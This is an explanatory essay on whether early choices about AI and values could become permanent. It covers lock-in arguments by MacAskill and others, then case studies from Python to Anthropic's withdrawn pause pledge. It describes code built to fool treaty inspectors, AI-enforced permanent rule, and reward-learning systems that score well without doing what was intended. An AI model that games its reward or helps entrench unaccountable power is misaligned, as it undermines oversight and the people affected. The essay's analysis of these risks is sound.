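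Rival countries could try to share such a system by jointly building machines to enforce a treaty. Each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them. Assadi illustrates how hard that could be with the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to hide a fault in innocent-looking code. The fictional task was to write software for inspectors who check that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. MacAskill hopes that researchers will learn to read an AGI's goals directly from its weights, which would make such cheating harder.

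### Rulers, successors and star systems

MacAskill's essay adds several other ways influence could last. One is that a ruler might not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate his personality, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let a human ruler stay in power, but it would not let him copy himself.

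Rulers who die could still design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator who built a population to approve of him might not need secret police. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give each new generation the moral views of the old one. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on the same process.

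People might also change their own beliefs and preferences. A believer could make themselves unable to lose their faith, whatever the evidence, or choose to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to. Preferences like these can persist because the person no longer wants to undo them.

Lasting control also depends on avoiding upheavals. At technological maturity, a hypothetical state in which people have discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would no longer upset existing arrangements. A group that held most of the world's power would then face no serious rivals. MacAskill thinks this could be especially bad because people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

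Finally, power could become stable without anyone dominating, if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. This may be true of star systems because of the distances between them. Whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, and MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. The rule for dividing up the stars, such as an auction or first come, first served, might affect who holds power for billions of years.

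### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a new world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will rule for another 20, and then use those 20 years to do the same for another 40. If this continues indefinitely, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

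Whether those in power can keep it permanently depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one stage to the next, where each stage is twice as long as the one before. If they have a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, we calculate that they have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which take about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty, which take about ten million years. If the risk stays constant, they will eventually lose power. But if it starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, their chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. To have a chance of keeping power permanently, they have to keep reducing the risk per stage even as the stages get longer.

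MacAskill gives many historical examples of people trying to entrench their power or beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that had disappeared by 1350. His examples show that the desire is common, but they are less informative about whether one success leads to a longer-lasting one. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and the Khmer Rouge's less than four. Neither had AGI, which MacAskill argues would make the difference.

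An early choice might also become permanent just by lasting until somebody has the means to preserve it. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in modified form for more than two centuries. If the United States developed superintelligence first and used AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very long run in a direction they wanted. John Adams wrote in 1787 that the new American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", though he could not have foreseen this way of preserving them.

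Karnofsky describes a ratchet that works in the same direction. A free society can lock itself in at any time, but a locked-in society may never be able to become free. If a free society had a 1 per cent chance of lock-in each century, it would have a 63 per cent chance of being locked in after 10,000 years. This assumes that nobody can undo the lock-in and that free societies don't get better at avoiding it.

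### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, an event that changed the odds to about 79 to 21 would remove a third of the variance. A one in three chance that this century settles the matter completely would have the same effect on average.

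MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Extinction matters less than it seems to partly because something might replace us. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50 per cent, only a quarter of such extinctions would leave that region empty for good.

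He presents the figure of a third as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model. The estimate depends heavily on AGI arriving this century. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 90 per cent chance of that when he wrote in 2025. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. Someone who expected AGI to arrive slowly, or much later, would have little reason to accept his estimate.

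Variance can also fall without anyone deliberately influencing the outcome. If two evenly matched countries compete for control of the world and one wins by luck, the result may settle much of what follows. So MacAskill's estimate of a third doesn't measure how much of the reduction anyone could deliberately influence.

### Minds that keep changing

Technologies that let people lock in their values could also let them change those values more often. Someone who can edit their own preferences might experiment with new ones, follow a fashion, or give in to social pressure they would resist today. A commenter on the Forethought summary also expects some long-lived beings to create others unlike themselves, and doubts that a world of rival immortals would become stable.

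MacAskill would presumably reply that permanent changes accumulate while temporary ones come and go. That is a good reason to expect many people's values to become fixed eventually, but these may not be the values they started with. Suppose a person has a 5 per cent chance each year of changing some value and a 1 per cent chance of fixing the current one forever. The person will eventually fix on a value, but the chance that this happens before the first change is only about one in six. An early actor who shaped the original value would probably lose that influence before it became permanent.

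Competition could change values even if nobody wanted to experiment. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed than hunter-gatherers and suffered more disease, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without humanity ever deciding that they should. Digital minds could evolve much faster, because their makers could copy and modify them to suit particular jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that they might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

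Assadi considers three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between governments, or a strong defensive advantage that lets groups ignore their rivals. The last of these has some historical precedent. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life for so long partly because farmers couldn't reach them. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

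P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are also missing. Assadi doesn't offer his own numbers. Someone who chose 60, 70 and 80 per cent would get a probability of at least 34 per cent. To dismiss the possibility, a person has to be very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist, and a world government that lasted only a million years would still leave most of the future open to competition.

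Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition than any other source of change. But he thinks competition may end, because the first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead, or because the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. He adds that even continued competition could have a predictable result, such as a galaxy full of beings that do little except gather resources. That future would last, but early choices would have little effect on it, since the same traits would win whatever the starting conditions.

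### Can liberal institutions keep correcting themselves?

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, challenges the case for lock-in. Goldstein and Salib point out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and that no such institution has ever existed. They think the important question is how one could arise, which is more about politics than about technology.

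Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder for anyone in a liberal democracy to gain that kind of dominance. Goldstein and Salib ask why people with different values, who already have contracts and laws to make their promises credible, would want an AI-enforced bargain to last forever. They also stress that democracy corrects errors. Voters who can tell that things are going badly can remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. This becomes more valuable in the far future, when policy will be more uncertain and there will be more danger that bad rulers stay on.

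Nobody has ever dominated the world, but this is only moderately reassuring because nobody has had the means. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. If a country that has 15 per cent today increased its output relative to everyone else's by the same factor, it would reach about 75 per cent. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, but a lead that large could provide one. AGI could also emerge somewhere else first, or a democracy could stop being one.

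Goldstein and Salib don't think the first owners of space would control it forever. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners sell resources to people who can use them better, and an owner who refuses to sell gives others a reason to invent substitutes.

This is a good argument that first owners may not keep using what they claim. But owners who sell get paid, so early ownership can still make someone rich for a very long time. Rockefeller also died, and a government with far more power than Standard Oil broke the company up in 1911. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack and their owners never aged, the owners need not lose them to death or to a stronger government.

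Democracy would need changes to survive, because elections can't correct mistakes for long if one side can manufacture voters. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and so buy elections. They suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast they reproduce, or denying a vote to those that only serve an owner.

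If Goldstein and Salib are right, liberal institutions could themselves be a very persistent early choice. Policies would keep changing while the procedures for changing them stayed in place. Karnofsky describes a similar possible long-run future, in which people deliberately protect diversity and freedom from both permanent rulers and unrestrained competition. He thinks that deciding this century whether the world gets that future would be among the most important decisions in history, even though much would remain unsettled.

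### Is this century so special?

Many of these arguments imply that people alive now could have far more influence than almost anyone else who ever lives. MacAskill argued in an earlier paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), that this is unlikely. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that we live at the "hinge of history". MacAskill interprets this as a claim about how much good a person can expect to do with a given amount of resources now, compared with other times.

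His first argument concerns base rates. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion will, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is in that group as if they are not. For a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three.

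Evidence can overcome very low starting odds. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is almost impossibly unlikely, yet looking at the cards is enough to convince us of it. MacAskill replies that living at the hinge of history, the most important moment ever, is more like dealing a shuffled pack in perfect order, which should make us suspect that nobody shuffled it. People who seem to be living at such a moment should similarly suspect a mistake in their reasoning. In the third century BC, the adviser Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king did unify China, and much of his system of government outlasted him, but the dynasty fell within about fifteen years.

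MacAskill also argues that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to do good would have done better to pass their money on to us, because people then knew little science and accepted slavery and torture. If knowledge keeps improving, later people should be able to use resources better than we can. This is another form of the foreseeability problem, and a reason to wait unless the chance to influence the future will soon disappear.

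MacAskill thought the best reply is that growth is unusually fast. When growth is fast, the world develops new technologies quickly, so it is more likely to reach one that decides the future. He notes that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around now. That is far higher than the base rate suggests, but it doesn't single out the present century. Karnofsky calculates that growth can continue at today's pace for only about 80 more centuries. Dividing the 10 per cent equally among those centuries gives the present one about a 1 in 800 chance.

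If AI compressed most of the remaining growth into this century, nearly all of the 10 per cent would fall in this century. A one in three chance of that would make the figure a little over 3 per cent. How special this century looks therefore depends mostly on how likely we think such a growth explosion is. MacAskill also observed that fast change makes long-term plans less reliable, so people may be better able to decide well at some other time, even if more is decided this century than in any other.

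His 2025 essay doesn't strictly contradict the paper. A third of the variance can be settled in one century even if later moments are more influential and nobody in that century is among the million most influential people. But in 2020 he complained that the case for lock-in rested on informal arguments, without data or well-understood mechanisms, and most of his own later case is open to the same complaint. Copying digital information reliably is ordinary engineering, but whether someone will gain enough power to use it, and want to keep the same values forever, is still a matter of judgement.

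## Which early choices in AI have lasted

AI might one day help somebody make a choice permanent, but it is also a young technology, and we can follow the early choices people made about it. These include a programming language, a network design, a number in a European law and a company's promise to pause. The record is short, but the technology has changed a great deal in that time.

### Eight doublings in three years

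METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

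GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, whereas the American population took two centuries to double six times. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works alone.

These figures are rough. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it has. Even below that, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, nearly four doublings wide. The rate of growth is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that errors in the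 human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The doublings also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings fall in that easier range.

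Progress on ordinary work has probably been slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models designed new tests of AI in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research to argue that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models can do grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

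Surviving even eight full doublings would be only weak evidence that a choice is durable. Suppose we think it equally likely that a choice made in early 2023 has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing each year or a 10 per cent chance of disappearing with each doubling. Its chance of still being in use after three years and eight doublings is 94 per cent in the first case and 43 per cent in the second. Finding it still in use raises the probability of the first case only from 50 to 69 per cent. Surviving another three years at the same pace would raise it to 83 per cent.

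### Python and the reward function

Around 2019, AI researchers' habit of writing programs in Python looked as though it might be hard to change. Python is easy to use but lets through many mistakes that stricter languages catch before a program runs. Google was then adapting a stricter language, Swift, for machine learning. It ended the project in 2021, and Python is still the standard.

The software that researchers use from within Python changed more easily. Google's TensorFlow was the most popular tool for building neural networks in 2017, but within a few years most researchers had moved to Facebook's PyTorch, which didn't require them to learn a new language. Python's survival probably doesn't matter much for safety, since the mistakes that worry people most in AI have little to do with mixing up types of data.

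The other habit, which mattered more, was in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to increase a score called its reward. Researchers usually wrote the scoring rule themselves, for example by using the number of points in a video game. For more complicated tasks, it is hard to write a rule that captures everything people want, and a system can find ways to score well without doing what they intended. Safety researchers hoped the field would switch to having systems learn the reward from people's judgements.

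Training on human preferences caught on, at least for chatbots. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which it described in 2022, partly by having people compare pairs of answers and training a second model to predict their preferences. ChatGPT used a similar method. But from 2024, companies increasingly also trained models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, but it is harder to do where success is ill-defined. Someone who campaigned in 2019 against rewards fixed in advance would have seemed to be winning in 2022 but losing ground by 2025. Fixed rewards regained ground because they improved performance, and the earlier habit of using them had little to do with it.

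### The hardware lottery

Researchers' choices also depend on which computers they can get. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. But training a large network means multiplying huge tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were badly suited to that. Much of the special hardware of the 1980s was designed for a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules. LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students were expected to know, were also designed for symbolic AI.

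Neural networks caught up because of graphics processing units (GPUs), which were made for video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and games need this to draw a scene. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

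Symbolic AI's early advantage lasted for decades and then disappeared. Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole delay in neural networks' success, because they also needed large collections of labelled data, which arrived late too. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But the need for different hardware was foreseeable, since researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks would require massively parallel computers. They couldn't have guessed that people who played video games would pay for the development of that hardware.

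Hooker worries that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. A new chip typically took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if it would be used for more than three years. At the recent pace METR measured, three years is about eight doublings. A chip designer has to bet on methods that will last that long, which favours methods already in use.

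*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, could hold back alternatives. But researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which would help create a market for those chips.

### Transformers and CUDA

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text. Its central operation, attention, weighs how relevant each word is to every other word. Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs.

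The larger of the original models took about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 24 doublings of training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. (Companies no longer publish full designs of their best models, but Grok 4 is almost certainly a transformer.)

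We are discussing the transformer because it lasted, so its survival is weaker evidence of sturdiness than it would otherwise be. An early choice with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each doubling would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting as long as the transformer has. But if there had been a dozen such designs in 2017, each with that 8 per cent chance and independent of the others, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was still in use.

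The transformer's overall design has lasted longer than most of its components, as with Intel's instruction set. Engineers have changed how it represents word order, and many large models now use only some of their parts for each word, which saves computation.

Attention now has alternatives. When a text doubles in length, full attention has to compare four times as many pairs of words, while Mamba, a design from 2023, needs only about twice as much computation. Mamba's strongest successors are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use a method that needs less computation in about three quarters of their layers and keep full attention in the rest. Another alternative, text diffusion, produces a rough version of a whole passage and refines it, but most text-diffusion models still contain a transformer. Developers might therefore replace the transformer one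 layer at a time.

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in 2007 and made it work on ordinary gaming cards, so students could use it without buying special equipment. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of those cards to train AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many others to try neural networks. Nvidia's chips have since changed almost completely, and now include circuits designed for transformers, but they still run CUDA.

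A large installed base of code and skills protects CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but that protection is weakest among the biggest buyers. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford engineers to rewrite its software, and it doesn't need to wait for anyone else to switch. A university laboratory usually can't afford to do this. PyTorch also makes switching easier, because the same program can often run on another company's chips with few changes.

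AI could make switching easier still. Translating a program for another chip is the kind of work models do best, because a computer can check that the new version gives the same results and runs fast enough. If that happens, AI progress that CUDA helped make possible would weaken CUDA's lock-in, though Nvidia could still keep its customers by making better chips.

### Chatbots and their users' beliefs

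Chatbots may also narrow the range of beliefs their users hold. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. By "lock-in" they mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, lock-in is irreversible.

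In that model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which they trust to a degree λ₂. The AI bases its estimate on what the people believe, trusting each of them to a degree λ₁. A trust of 1 means treating somebody else's estimate as equal to one's own. Nobody realises that the AI's answer already contains their own evidence, so they count it twice, and the AI then learns from the result. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone becomes confident of a wrong answer if

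(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the left side is 4, so the group gets stuck. With both at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. Above the threshold, errors in the earliest measurements grow, so they largely determine which wrong answer the group settles on.

The condition is easy to meet in a large group if the AI trusts each person as much as it would in a small one. If it instead averages their views, its trust in each person is 1/(N − 1). The left side of the condition is then λ₂, and the group gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

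Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person started with an opinion from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the model that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But language models may be much easier to persuade than people, and the researchers had told the simulated people to consult the authority and update their views.

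The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, particularly ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version replaced an old one, since newer versions had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who was writing, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but the change was statistically significant on only two.

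The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing what they believed. A year of conversations is too short to show that a belief has become hard to change. A randomised trial that altered some users' chatbots and followed their opinions for years would be a much better test.

### Laws with a number in them

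Early AI laws had to specify which models they covered, and several did so by training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year, and at that rate it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happened or can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
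| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can change the number without a new act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | From 2027 a state agency recommends updates every year, and legislators decide |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4 was probably already above the threshold when the Act became law. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Far fewer models had passed 10²⁶ by mid-2025. The first was probably Grok 3, which appeared a month after Trump revoked the executive order.

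Grok 4's training used about 50 times the EU's figure, so the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. It can also miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, because developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations takes only about 10²⁴ two years later.

The people who wrote these rules expected some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. Biden's order also let the Commerce Department update the order's definition, but that flexibility didn't help once a new president opposed the order itself.

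California reused the 10²⁶ threshold eight months after the executive order it came from was revoked, perhaps because companies and officials already knew the number. A threshold can therefore last by being copied into new laws, even as growth in training compute changes which models it covers.

### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. It removed that promise 29 months later, in February 2026. METR's time horizon had doubled between seven and eight times in that period.

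Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models.

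Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is hard. Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's explanation may be sincere, and the critics may still be right that outsiders could no longer rely on the pledge. Competition had made the pledge harder to keep, and Anthropic was able to withdraw it.

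The reasoning is compatible with a pause that everyone joins. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

The commitment to stop work in Anthropic's 2023 policy has disappeared, but other parts of the policy have lasted better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks for deciding which safety measures a more capable model needs, and California now requires large developers to have one. Publishing a framework costs a company very little compared with stopping work.

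Anthropic's revised policy set a line at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line and invited METR to check.

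After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its line. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. If METR is right and other companies are seeing the same, early choices that fade with each doubling will now fade in roughly half as many years.

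Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. But as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, companies still decide whether to allow such access, so Anthropic could withdraw it as it withdrew the pledge.
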